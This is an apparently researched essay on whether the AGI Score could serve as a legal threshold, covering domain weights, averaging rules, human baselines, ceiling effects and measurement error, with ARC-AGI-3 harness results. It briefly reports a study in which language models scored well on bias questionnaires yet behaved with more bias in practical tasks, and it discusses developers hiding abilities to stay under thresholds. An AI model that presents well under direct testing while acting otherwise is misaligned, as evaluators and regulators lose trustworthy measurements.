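An argument from the AGI Score to a legal duty has the same weakness. Even if Hendrycks and colleagues graded a model perfectly and economists showed that human-level AI would displace workers, a legislature would still need evidence that "human-level" meant the same thing in both studies. It may be easier to test directly for whatever the law is meant to prevent.

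### Do human tests keep their meaning for machines?

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which tests designed for humans looked sound but ranked AI systems wrongly. The researchers gave 17 language models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then gave the models related practical tasks. They compared sexism scores with the wording of reference letters for men and women, and racism scores with the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users who were moving house.

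Models with higher sexism scores on the questionnaires tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, roughly what psychologists expect in people. But for both sexism and racism, models that scored better on the questionnaire tended to behave worse in the practical task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its reference letters for women with praise for their warmth. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter may not.

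These tests measured attitudes, whereas the AGI Score measures abilities. A model can deny being sexist without changing how it writes letters, but it can't get an integral right without some way of finding the answer. The study therefore doesn't show that the AGI Score ranks models incorrectly. But the main evidence for a general factor is that test scores correlate, and the study shows that these correlations can look the same in models as in people even when the scores don't predict what a model does.

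Ability tests can also measure something different in a model than in a person. Khoja and Hiscott's results suggest that picture puzzles test a model's visual perception more than its reasoning. The format of a question can also affect a model's answers more than a person's. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on a sexism questionnaire, one small model kept only 19% of its original answers.

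Jung and colleagues chose not to run a factor analysis because the method assumes a sample of separate individuals, and they argue that nobody has settled what counts as an individual among language models. This is also a problem for the general-factor studies. Ilić and Gignac had to discard 85% of their models to get a sample they considered distinct, and even distinct models learn from much of the same text. However, they got very similar results when they repeated the analysis on two larger samples.

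### A checklist without a general factor

Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably reply that they present their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can grade, so its list of human abilities can set a target for AI whether or not machines have a general factor. Examiners can likewise test drivers on parking, road signs and emergency stops without showing that these skills correlate, as long as they agree that a competent driver has all of them. CHC theory can guide what goes on the list. Reynolds accepts this use of the theory because it stops a set of tests from consisting entirely of one familiar kind of task.

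The reply is strongest at 100%. About 800 million sets of whole-number domain scores add up to 57, but only one adds up to 100. A system at 100% has passed everything, so it doesn't matter how the points compare or how much weight each domain has. A ban that began at exactly 100% could be based on the checklist alone.

The score is a much weaker measure of general ability at 80% than at 100%, because the missing 20% could include something essential, just as someone who passes 80% of a driving test might have failed the braking section. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this when they warn about the total score and admit that the results depend on the weights. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which is hard to reconcile with a score that simply adds the parts together.

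Hendrycks and colleagues also concede that different people may give the same system different AGI Scores, and they expect readers to judge whether each grader was reasonable. That works in a public debate, but in a prosecution the defence would hire a grader whose score fell just below the legal threshold.

The checklist also leaves out some of what people usually mean by "general". A system that passes every listed task might have broad ability, or it might depend on short tasks, familiar formats and questions close to its training data. Reynolds points out that the same passing marks fit both explanations, and that adding more domains does not by itself show which is correct. A statute could avoid the problem by applying to "systems that pass these tests" instead of "generally intelligent systems", but the legislature would then have to explain why passing these tests should create a legal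 duty.

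## Choosing weights and an averaging rule for an uneven profile

Below 100%, a model's total depends on how much each domain counts. GPT-5 averaged about 97% in the three domains that most resemble schoolwork (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) and 40% in the other seven. Hendrycks and colleagues weight each domain at 10%, so the three school domains make up 30% of the total weight. The table shows how the total changes as that share varies, if the domains within each group still count equally.

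| Weight on the three school domains | Weight on the other seven | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 46% |
| 30% (the published weights) | 70% | 27% | 57% |
| 60% | 40% | 41% | 74% |

A legislature could defend any of these rows. It might give the school domains 60% of the weight if it was worried about office jobs, which consist largely of reading, writing and calculating, or 10% if it thought memory and perception were the main obstacles to human-level AI.

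Small changes in the weights can move a model's score across a trigger. If the trigger is 60%, GPT-5 falls below it under the published weights but above it if the school domains get 36% of the total weight instead of 30%. If the trigger is 80%, GPT-5 stays below it unless those domains get more than 70%. Drafters can do this arithmetic in advance and avoid a trigger that current models would cross after a slight change in the weights.

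GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The gap between them also stays close to 30 points in every row of the table. The score is therefore a fairly robust way to rank these two models or describe progress from one to the other. But a trigger depends on whether a model's score reaches a fixed threshold, and changing the weights can move GPT-5's score by 28 points.

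### Who should set the weights

Governments have faced this problem for decades with composite scores for innovation, competitiveness and sustainability. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission's research centre, describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which the OECD warns can disguise a lack of evidence about what matters.

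Even equal weighting is ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten domains equally, but they could have given equal weight to the 47 abilities inside those domains. GPT-5 would then score 54%. Speed, which has ten abilities, would get 21% of the weight, and memory retrieval, which has two, would get 4%.

The OECD handbook applies five ways of choosing weights to the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents, internet use and schooling. Finland ranked first under all five, though it tied for first under one. South Korea ranked from second to sixth, and Norway from fifth to sixteenth. The choice of weights matters most for countries with uneven results, and current AI models have very uneven results.

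One of the five methods derives weights from factor analysis. It would suit the AGI Score badly because it gives little weight to any indicator that doesn't move with the others. Both models score zero in long-term memory storage, so the analysis would have no basis for giving that domain any weight, and a rule meant to detect human-level AI would leave out the ability these models most obviously lack.

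Another method is to give each expert 100 points to share among the indicators and average the results. The OECD considers this workable for up to 10 or 12 indicators, so a panel could weight the ten domains this way but would struggle with the 47 abilities. The OECD also suggests that ordinary voters should act as the experts when the choice is between broad goals, such as economic growth and the environment. By the same logic, a legislature that wants to know which abilities matter most for public policy should vote on the weights itself rather than adopt those in a research paper.

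Components with equal nominal weights can also contribute unequally to differences between total scores if some vary more than others, as Reynolds points out. On-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage each carry 10% of the weight in the AGI Score, but reasoning accounts for seven of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, and memory storage accounts for none.

### Averages that penalise weakness

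Weights set how much each domain counts, and the averaging rule determines whether a strength in one domain can make up for a weakness in another (compensability). The AGI Score uses an arithmetic mean, which allows full compensation. GPT-5 got none of the four points for avoiding hallucination and all four for speech recognition, and its total is the same as if those two scores were reversed.

Reynolds accepts this in a score that only describes a system but objects to it where a failure in one component should be decisive. For example, if a legal research tool invents citations, its skill with numbers doesn't make its memos safer to file.

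There is also a technical objection to adding the domain scores. According to the OECD handbook, a sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two components does not depend on the values of the others. Its example of a failure is air pollutants that together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Mental abilities probably fail this condition too, because a good memory is worth more to a system that can reason about what it remembers. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call the ten abilities "deeply interdependent".

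Other averages let a high score compensate less for a low one. Suppose a system is tested in only two domains and scores 90% in one and 10% in the other. Its arithmetic mean is 50%. The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives 30%. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals (1 divided by each score) and then takes the reciprocal of the result, which gives 18%. The minimum is the lower score, 10%. A system that scores 50% in both domains would get 50% under all four rules.

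The OECD handbook has a similar example with four indicators. A country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 6 on all four, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this idea to the AGI Score. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, because human abilities depend on one another and complex systems are often limited by their weakest part. Fourati therefore uses the generalized mean, a single formula that contains all four rules above:

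M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and p sets how far high scores can offset low ones. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. The result is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity.

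Fourati doesn't want to pick one value of p. The minimum, for instance, would stay at zero for any model without long-term memory, however much the model improved elsewhere. Fourati instead calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, with p running from −1 to 1

| Rule | Value of p | Scores of 90% and 10% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
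|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 50% | 27% | 58% |
| Between arithmetic and geometric | 0.5 | 40% | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | −∞ | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's coherence score | −1 to 1 | 31.5% | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues give.)

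The same test results put GPT-5 more than halfway to AGI in the first row and about a quarter of the way in the last. Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1, arguing that higher values are too generous and lower ones too harsh to show progress. That reasoning is sensible for a research index but wouldn't settle an argument in court.

Fourati also offers outside evidence for the lower figures. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard collection of language tasks, close to its 7%. I don't think this comparison is strong evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and other benchmarks would support the higher figures. Fourati's appendix lists the later GPT-5.1 at 17.6% on ARC-AGI-2 but 94% on a mathematics competition.

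### The trouble with zero

A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5 scored zero in long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean is 0%. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth and describes this constant as the lowest ability that a test could detect. The result depends heavily on the constant. The table applies the formulas to GPT-5's published 57% profile, changing only the constant that replaces its zero.

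| Memory storage score used | Geometric mean | Fourati's coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| One billionth (10⁻⁹) | 8% | 22% |
| One millionth (10⁻⁶) | 15% | 23% |
| One thousandth (10⁻³) | 31% | 28% |
| 0.1 (one of the ten points earned) | 49% | 48% |
| 0.3 (three of the ten points earned) | 54% | 54% |

The first three rows describe the same model with the same test results, yet the geometric mean almost quadruples. A statute that used the geometric mean would have to specify the constant, and no experiment could show which constant was right. Fourati's coherence score varies much less, from 22% to 28%, because most of the area under its curve comes from values of p above zero, where the constant has little effect.

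But the coherence score can also jump after a small change. If GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage, its AGI Score would rise from 57% to 58%, while its coherence score would rise from 23% to 48%. Fourati describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 gets 30% for memory, and treats the large gain as a merit because the measure rewards fixing the worst weakness. For a trigger, such a jump is a serious problem, because one point out of 100 would put GPT-5 over a 40% threshold.

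That point could easily be disputed. One critic argues in *A Bad Definition of AGI* that the zero was inevitable once Hendrycks and colleagues barred external tools from the memory tests. The critic also asks why they treat a searchable database as a workaround but let GPT-5 reason in writing before it answers, which uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. If a regulator counted a chatbot's saved notes as part of the system, the model might well pass the test of remembering a user's preferences and earn its first point, which would roughly double the coherence score.

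A zero doesn't always mean a complete lack of ability. GPT-5's zero for visual reasoning, for example, includes a near miss on part of one benchmark. When a harsh pass mark turns a near miss into a zero, an arithmetic mean loses only the points at stake, while a geometric mean also reduces the credit for every other ability.

Fourati also applies geometric means inside the domains. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning then drops from 70% to 19%, and its scores for vision, hearing and speed fall almost to zero. Fourati concludes that even 24% overall is an upper bound. However, most of the drop in reasoning comes from one failed test, a card-sorting task worth a single point. If GPT-5 had passed it, the same calculation would have given 76%. Dividing the abilities more finely will produce more zeros and lower the model's score.

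The averaging rule makes much less difference when no score is zero. Fourati also tried the coherence score on 17 ordinary benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose lowest benchmark score was 23.4%, got a coherence score of 67%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 72%. The coherence score is therefore a reasonable measure of balance for a model with weak areas, but it is fragile if the model scores zero in any of them.

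### How the Human Development Index handled it

The United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, education and income into one score for each country. Until 2010 the index used an arithmetic mean, so a country could make up for short lives with high incomes. The UN then switched to a geometric mean. Its *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that the switch addressed one of the most serious criticisms of the old formula. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa* describes the principle behind the switch, that the less a country has of something, the more it gains from an improvement.

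The Human Development Index's switch from an arithmetic to a geometric mean lowered scores most in countries with uneven development, but it had only a moderate effect on rankings. China, for example, scored 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income on a scale from 0 to 1. Because none of these is near zero, the two means are close, at 0.673 (arithmetic) and 0.663 (geometric). But GPT-5's total falls from 57% to 15% or less under a geometric mean, if a constant of one millionth or smaller is used to keep its zero score from making the whole result zero.

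The UN also had to choose a zero point for each scale. It chose 20 years for life expectancy and $163 a year, or about 45 cents a day, for income. Because these choices affect comparisons between countries, the UN tried to base them on rough estimates of what a society needs to survive. The $163 figure was Zimbabwe's income per person in 2008, the lowest on record. Under the new formula, a country with that income still gets an HDI of zero, however long its people live and however much schooling they have.

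In a related index of gender inequality, the UN replaced zeros with a constant, as Fourati does. It entered 0.1% as the share of women in parliament for countries that had none, both because a geometric mean can't handle a zero and because women in those countries do have some political influence. The second reason is the useful one for AI because it bases the constant on a fact about the world. A scorer could likewise ask how much a model without long-term memory can still do with its context window or saved notes. Answering that would take some research, but borrowing the UN's 0.1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 15% to 31%.

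The HDI is a weaker precedent for a legal trigger than it looks. It is mainly used to compare countries, and the new formula didn't change those comparisons much. Governments also normally want a higher score. The OECD notes that a geometric mean encourages countries to work on their weakest areas, since improvements there raise the score most. A developer facing new legal duties would want a lower score, and the same formula would encourage it to leave one domain at zero.

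### Floors, and which mistake is worse

Hendrycks and colleagues' example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory is a good test of any averaging rule. The system would pass a threshold of 80% on the arithmetic mean, but with Fourati's constant, its geometric mean is 25% and its coherence score is 38%.

A simpler way to exclude the system without memory is to set a minimum score in each domain. A statute might define AGI as at least 80% overall and at least 50% in every domain. Nobody would have to choose a constant or calculate an integral. GPT-5 would fail in five domains: working memory, both kinds of long-term memory, vision and speed. A developer could see which abilities fell short, and a court could check them one at a time. However, ten extra thresholds would create ten more places for a dispute over a single percentage point.

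Floors and strict averages also assume that every domain is essential. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth might score close to zero in auditory processing, yet few people would say they lacked general intelligence. The arithmetic mean would lower their score by up to ten points, while a floor would disqualify them outright. Before setting a floor, a legislature would need a reason to think the domain was necessary for whatever the law was about, and the case for memory is much stronger than the case for musical judgement.

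Whether a strict rule is cautious depends on what happens when a system reaches the threshold. Under the old contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, a declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it. A strict rule would have protected Microsoft against a premature claim. If reaching the threshold triggers safety duties, a strict rule protects the developer, and the public bears the risk of a dangerous system that misses the threshold because it is weak in one domain.

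A system that earns four points out of ten in every domain scores 40% under every averaging rule. The 90% system has full marks for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but scores 38% on Fourati's measure. Duties that began at 40% would therefore apply to the mediocre system and not to the nearly human one. Long-term memory also isn't obviously necessary for harm, since a system might design a pathogen or find a way into a power grid within a single long session.

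Strict rules also give developers more reason to hide an ability. If a developer switched off audio in a system with full marks, the arithmetic total would fall from 100% to 90%, but the geometric mean would fall to 25%, and a floor would exempt the system.

When p is above 1, the generalized mean instead gives extra weight to a system's strengths. As p rises, the result approaches the maximum, which is the score in the system's best domain. GPT-5 gets 65% when p is 2 and 100% at the maximum. Setting p above 1 suits a safety rule better in principle, because one exceptional ability may be enough to cause harm. In practice, a rule based on the maximum would cover any system with full marks in reading and writing, and the ten domains don't include a test of hacking or weapons design.

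A legislature could avoid much of this conflict by keeping the label separate from the duties. It could require minimum domain scores before anyone may call a system AGI in a contract or an advertisement, but have safety duties begin when the system's arithmetic total reaches a set level, with no minimums. A gap in one domain would then lower the total by at most ten points. The legislature could also skip the total and set conditions on individual domains, which would fit the percentile profiles in Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). If it uses a total, the OECD advises recalculating it with other plausible weights and averaging rules and publishing the range. For GPT-5, the three sets of weights at the start of this section give totals from 46% to 74%, so a threshold of 60%, which falls within that range, would need a better justification than one of 80%.

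## Setting the human baseline and the cap at 100%

Most adults, including most well-educated ones, would score below 100% on the AGI Score, because Hendrycks and colleagues reserve full marks for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every listed ability. They defined 100% using written task specifications and pass marks, without giving the full set of tests to a group of people. These pass marks imply several different human baselines.

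| Ability | The person a model has to match for full marks |
|---|---|
| Speed (ten tests) | The average well-educated adult |
| Producing ideas and words (six tests) | The typical well-educated adult |
| Science | A student with the top Advanced Placement grade, often around the 80th percentile or better among those who sit the exam |
| Pattern puzzles | Someone at the 90th percentile of a human population |
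| Algebra and geometry | A competitor in the state or national rounds of MathCounts, a US school contest |
| Calculus | A student who has gone on to functions of several variables |

Even the average-adult standard is hard to meet on all ten speed tests. About half of well-educated adults will beat the average on any one test, but only one in 11 will beat it on all ten if results follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, roughly the usual figure for mental tests. The typical well-educated adult would get about five points out of ten for speed. Other pass marks are lenient. For example, the one for SPACE, the visual-reasoning benchmark, is below the average person's score.

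A bill aimed at AI that can match an ordinary adult would therefore apply too late if its threshold were 100%. A legislature could instead pay several hundred adults to take the tests and set the threshold at their median score.

### Google DeepMind's sample of adults

Researchers at Google DeepMind want to begin with such a sample. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, they criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI Score, for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their framework has ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers would measure speed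 separately because it depends partly on hardware.

The evaluation has three stages:

1. **Test the system.** Scorers give it many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and at varied levels of difficulty. The tasks are held out, meaning that developers can't see them in advance and train on them. An independent third party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. **Test people on the same tasks.** The sample should be large and demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. The researchers chose adults with some schooling because real work draws on knowledge that people usually gain by then. Participants get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI.
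3. **Build a profile.** For each faculty, scorers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The result is ten percentiles, with no total.

The rule about tools could change the result considerably. The researchers would test a system together with its built-in tools, so a chatbot's saved notes would probably count as part of the system. For a fair comparison, people taking the same memory test would then need a notebook.

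The researchers describe three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything, but the researchers would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions, because no sample contains the full range of human ability.

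The middle profile is harder to meet than it sounds, because only about one adult in 11 would be above the median in all ten faculties, by the same arithmetic as for the speed tests. A statute that called a system with this profile "as capable as the average person" would understate its breadth.

A legislature couldn't have used the framework when it came out in March 2026, because the researchers considered the existing tests inadequate. Google announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

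### Why the best person makes a poor baseline

A stricter rule might require a system to do at least as well as the best person in the sample. The DeepMind researchers mention this option but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They are also inconsistent, because their text puts the third profile at the 99th percentile while their illustration shows a system above the sample maximum.

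A baseline set at the highest human score tends to rise as more people are tested. Suppose a regulator uses an IQ-style test with an average of 100, on which about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The best of 100 people will score about 138 on average, the best of 1,000 about 149 and the best of 10,000 about 158, while the median will stay close to 100. The regulator could therefore make the legal threshold much harder to reach just by recruiting more people.

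A similar problem led the ARC Prize Foundation to change the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved, and most of the public games were tried by about 10 to 15 people each. The foundation originally compared an AI's number of moves with that of the second-best human player. But in at least one game, finishing in the fewest moves depended on an early choice that players had to make before they could tell which option was best. A lucky player could set a baseline that others couldn't reach by reasoning well, so the foundation switched to the median player on each level.

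The size of the effect depends on the scoring formula, which appears in *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for such games:

Level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 50 moves, the median player takes 80, and an AI also takes 80. The AI scores (50/80)², or 39%, if the baseline is the second-best player, and 100% if it is the median player. ARC Prize Foundation reported that its changes raised scores by only half a percentage point overall. But frontier models were scoring below 1% in March 2026, and a model in the middle of the scale could have gained much more.

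The median player is also more able than a typical player, because the median covers only people who completed the level. In one public game, two of the 14 players finished the last level, so an AI there has to match the few who could finish it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

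A statute that uses a human baseline therefore has to specify who takes the test, what they are paid, how to treat the results of people who give up, and whether the threshold is a median, a percentile or a maximum. The test-takers should also suit the statute's purpose. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, recommends a comparison with human experts as often the most informative. It requires developers who include a human baseline to report at least the number of participants and their qualifications. Comparing a model with high-school graduates would be a poor way to decide whether it could help a trained biologist make a weapon. For a rule about persuasion, which the DeepMind researchers list under social cognition, a sample of the general public makes more sense.

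### Gains above the cap

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several checking programs.

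This achievement cannot raise the AGI Score of a model that already has all ten points in mathematics, as GPT-5 did in 2025. Earning those points requires nothing harder than school-contest problems, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but produced a new partial result. A model with ten points before that attempt would still have ten after the partial result or the full proof.

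Statisticians call this loss of information a ceiling effect. It occurs when a test or index cannot register improvement above a maximum. Two hypothetical systems that differ only in mathematics illustrate its effect on a total score.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ability | Solves contest and undergraduate problems | Proves theorems that have defeated experts for a century |
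| AGI Score points for mathematics | 10 | 10 |
| Points for the other nine domains | 54 | 54 |
| **AGI Score** | **64%** | **64%** |
| People outperformed in mathematics, in a sample of 1,000 adults | 990 | 1,000 |
| **Percentile in mathematics** | **99th** | **100th** |

If System B were slightly worse at judging music and lost one point, its total would be 63%. A law with a threshold of 64% would then exempt System B, even though it can do mathematics that no mathematician has managed, while covering the other system, which can do a student's homework.

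Percentiles help very little here. System B is only one percentile above System A, and a good professional mathematician would probably beat all 1,000 adults too. Once a system has outperformed everyone in the sample, no further improvement can change its percentile. A larger sample would separate the two systems slightly better, but no sample of people can show how far a system exceeds the best of them. The tasks can also have a ceiling, since both systems will answer everything correctly if the hardest question comes from an undergraduate course.

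Test designers often deal with a ceiling by writing a harder test. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as a moving target that requires new versions of its benchmark as AI improves. Three versions have appeared since 2019. That works for research, but a statute that named the first version would now refer to an outdated test, and one that named "the current version" would let a private foundation change the law. Harder tests also wouldn't remove the AGI Score's ceiling in mathematics, because its specification stops at contest and undergraduate problems, even though Hendrycks and colleagues let scorers use the best tests available.

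### Reasons to keep the cap

The cap is partly deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that current AIs are "far smarter on some specific tasks" than well-educated people, but they want to measure breadth. GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100%. If superhuman mathematics earned extra points, a successor could close that gap by proving enough theorems and still forget every conversation. The cap prevents superhuman mathematics from offsetting a lack of memory, but full marks in other areas can still offset it because the score is a simple average.

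The distortion could be large on AI GameStore, another set of game-based tests. According to *VISTA*, the scale sets the median human's performance on a game at 100 and has a maximum of 10,000. An AI that scored 10,000 on one game and the minimum of 1 on nine others would have a simple average of about 1,001. Someone who saw only that average might think the AI was ten times as good as a person, even though it failed nine of the ten games.

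The ARC Prize Foundation raised the maximum score for each level of a game from 100%, the human baseline, to 115%, because players who were far better than the baseline on almost every level could still end up below 100% overall after one slow level. An AI reaches the new maximum when it uses about 7% fewer moves than the median player, and using even fewer earns no more credit. The extra credit can make up for a slow level but not for an unfinished one, because a second cap limits the score for each game to the share of levels completed, with later levels counting for more. The overall score still can't exceed 100%.

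A cap also suits the question "Is this AGI?", which has a yes-or-no answer. If a system already matches a well-educated adult in mathematics, proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make it more general. It has to gain an ability it lacks, such as remembering what happened last week. Once it matches that adult in every ability on the list, it meets the definition, and additional strengths are irrelevant.

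Scores below the cap are also easier to check. Examiners can mark a calculus paper because they know the answers, and they could trust a 17-million-line proof because computers could verify every line. No such program exists for political strategy or persuasive writing. If a law depended on how far a system exceeded the best humans at such tasks, the experts on each side might be unable to judge the work.

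### Which rules a cap suits

A capped score suits rules about whether a system has reached human breadth. A regulator could use it to decide whether a company may advertise a product as AGI. It would have suited the old contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, in which some rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. It also suits a ban on systems that "match" people, if the legislature accepts a highly proficient adult as the standard.

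Because the AGI Score is capped at 100%, it can't be used for a rule that depends on how far a system exceeds people. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Such a system would score 100%, the same as one that only just passed every test. A law that required licences for human-level AI and banned superintelligence could use the AGI Score for the licences but would need another measure for the ban.

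The cap can hide progress even when the total score is well below 100%. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so a developer could keep improving both without raising its total score. This is a problem for rules about a single exceptional ability, since a system can become hazardous long before it has human breadth, and for rules whose duties grow with every improvement. Such rules need an open-ended index or a direct test of the ability in question.

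A legislature worried about System B could keep the capped AGI Score as a test of breadth and add a separate condition for mathematics, with professional mathematicians as the baseline. For example, duties might begin when a system solves research problems that a panel of specialists has tried and failed to solve. System B would meet that condition and System A would not, even though both score 64%.

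## Estimating the error in a score near the line

GPT-5's AGI Score has already changed once while the model stayed the same. It was 58% under an earlier version of the definition, the figure Fourati used, and is 57% under the current version by Hendrycks and colleagues. A one-point difference that hardly matters in a research paper would decide whether OpenAI had any duties under a law with a threshold of 58%.

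Hendrycks and colleagues give no margin of error for the 57%, and they expect different graders to reach different totals. Those totals could differ for at least eight reasons.

| Source of error or discretion | How it could change an AGI Score | Would the same grader find it by repeating the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | One grader picks harder puzzles than another | No |
| Pass marks | Another committee might have required 75% where this one required 80% | No |
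| Model mode | GPT-5 ran in "Auto" mode, but another grader might choose a different one | No |
| Tools | One grader counts a chatbot's saved notes and another doesn't | No |
| Chance | The model gives a different answer to the same question | Yes |
| Contamination | The developer trained the model on very similar questions | No |
| Whole points | A half-mastered ability has to earn a whole number of points | No |
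| The grader | One listener finds a synthetic voice natural and another finds it robotic | No |

Chance is the easiest of these to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* warns that a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps. Chance affects even a simple quiz. Suppose the pass mark is 90% on a set of 100 questions, and a model answers 88% of such questions correctly in the long run. It should fail, but it will pass by luck about one time in three.

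The choice of tasks can affect a score more than luck does. ARC Prize keeps one set of ARC-AGI-3 games public and holds another back for official tests. When it checks an outside submission, its policy is to consider the scores on the two sets in good agreement if they are within 15 percentage points of each other. That tolerance is reasonable for catching cheating but far too loose for a legal threshold. Both sets also come from the same designers, so scores on tasks from other designers could differ by more.

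Scoring in whole points also adds some error. If graders rounded each of the 47 abilities to the nearest point, rounding alone could typically move the total by up to about two points. In practice, many of the pass marks round scores down, because a near miss earns nothing.

Aguilera Briones argues that definitions of AGI contain hidden choices that largely determine the verdict. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. The AGI Score handles the choice of humans and tasks fairly well, because it describes its tasks and usually states a pass mark, but it leaves much about the conditions to the grader. These conditions can easily outweigh everything else in the table, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show.

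### One model, two results

Astra's two headline scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, were each the best of six runs. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort with the standard harness and at the same six with a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
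| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The level of effort changed the score by about three points with the adapter and by 45 points with the standard harness. A legal threshold of 60% would have covered Astra in seven of these 12 runs and exempted it in the other five.

On the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of an average, so the table can't show whether this odd result was luck or a real feature of the model. The adapter's 99.9% also comes from a single run, so it may be only the luckiest of six similar runs. OpenAI chose that figure for its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

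The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains between moves. In the standard version, Astra keeps any notes it writes but loses the private reasoning behind them. The adapter keeps that reasoning and also condenses the conversation when it gets too long (compaction).

Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI objected to the standard test conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates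 that the average human tester scored 48%.

### Which result should count

The case for the adapter is that it tests the product people use. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT. A person playing the same games doesn't forget their plan after every move, so a harness that erases the model's plan arguably tests it under a handicap. The adapter turns on two settings that are available to any developer who pays for access to OpenAI's models, and it gives no hints about the games.

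The argument for the standard harness is that it treats every company's model alike, whereas under the adapter, a difference between two models' scores could come from their makers' memory systems. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under standard conditions, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down.

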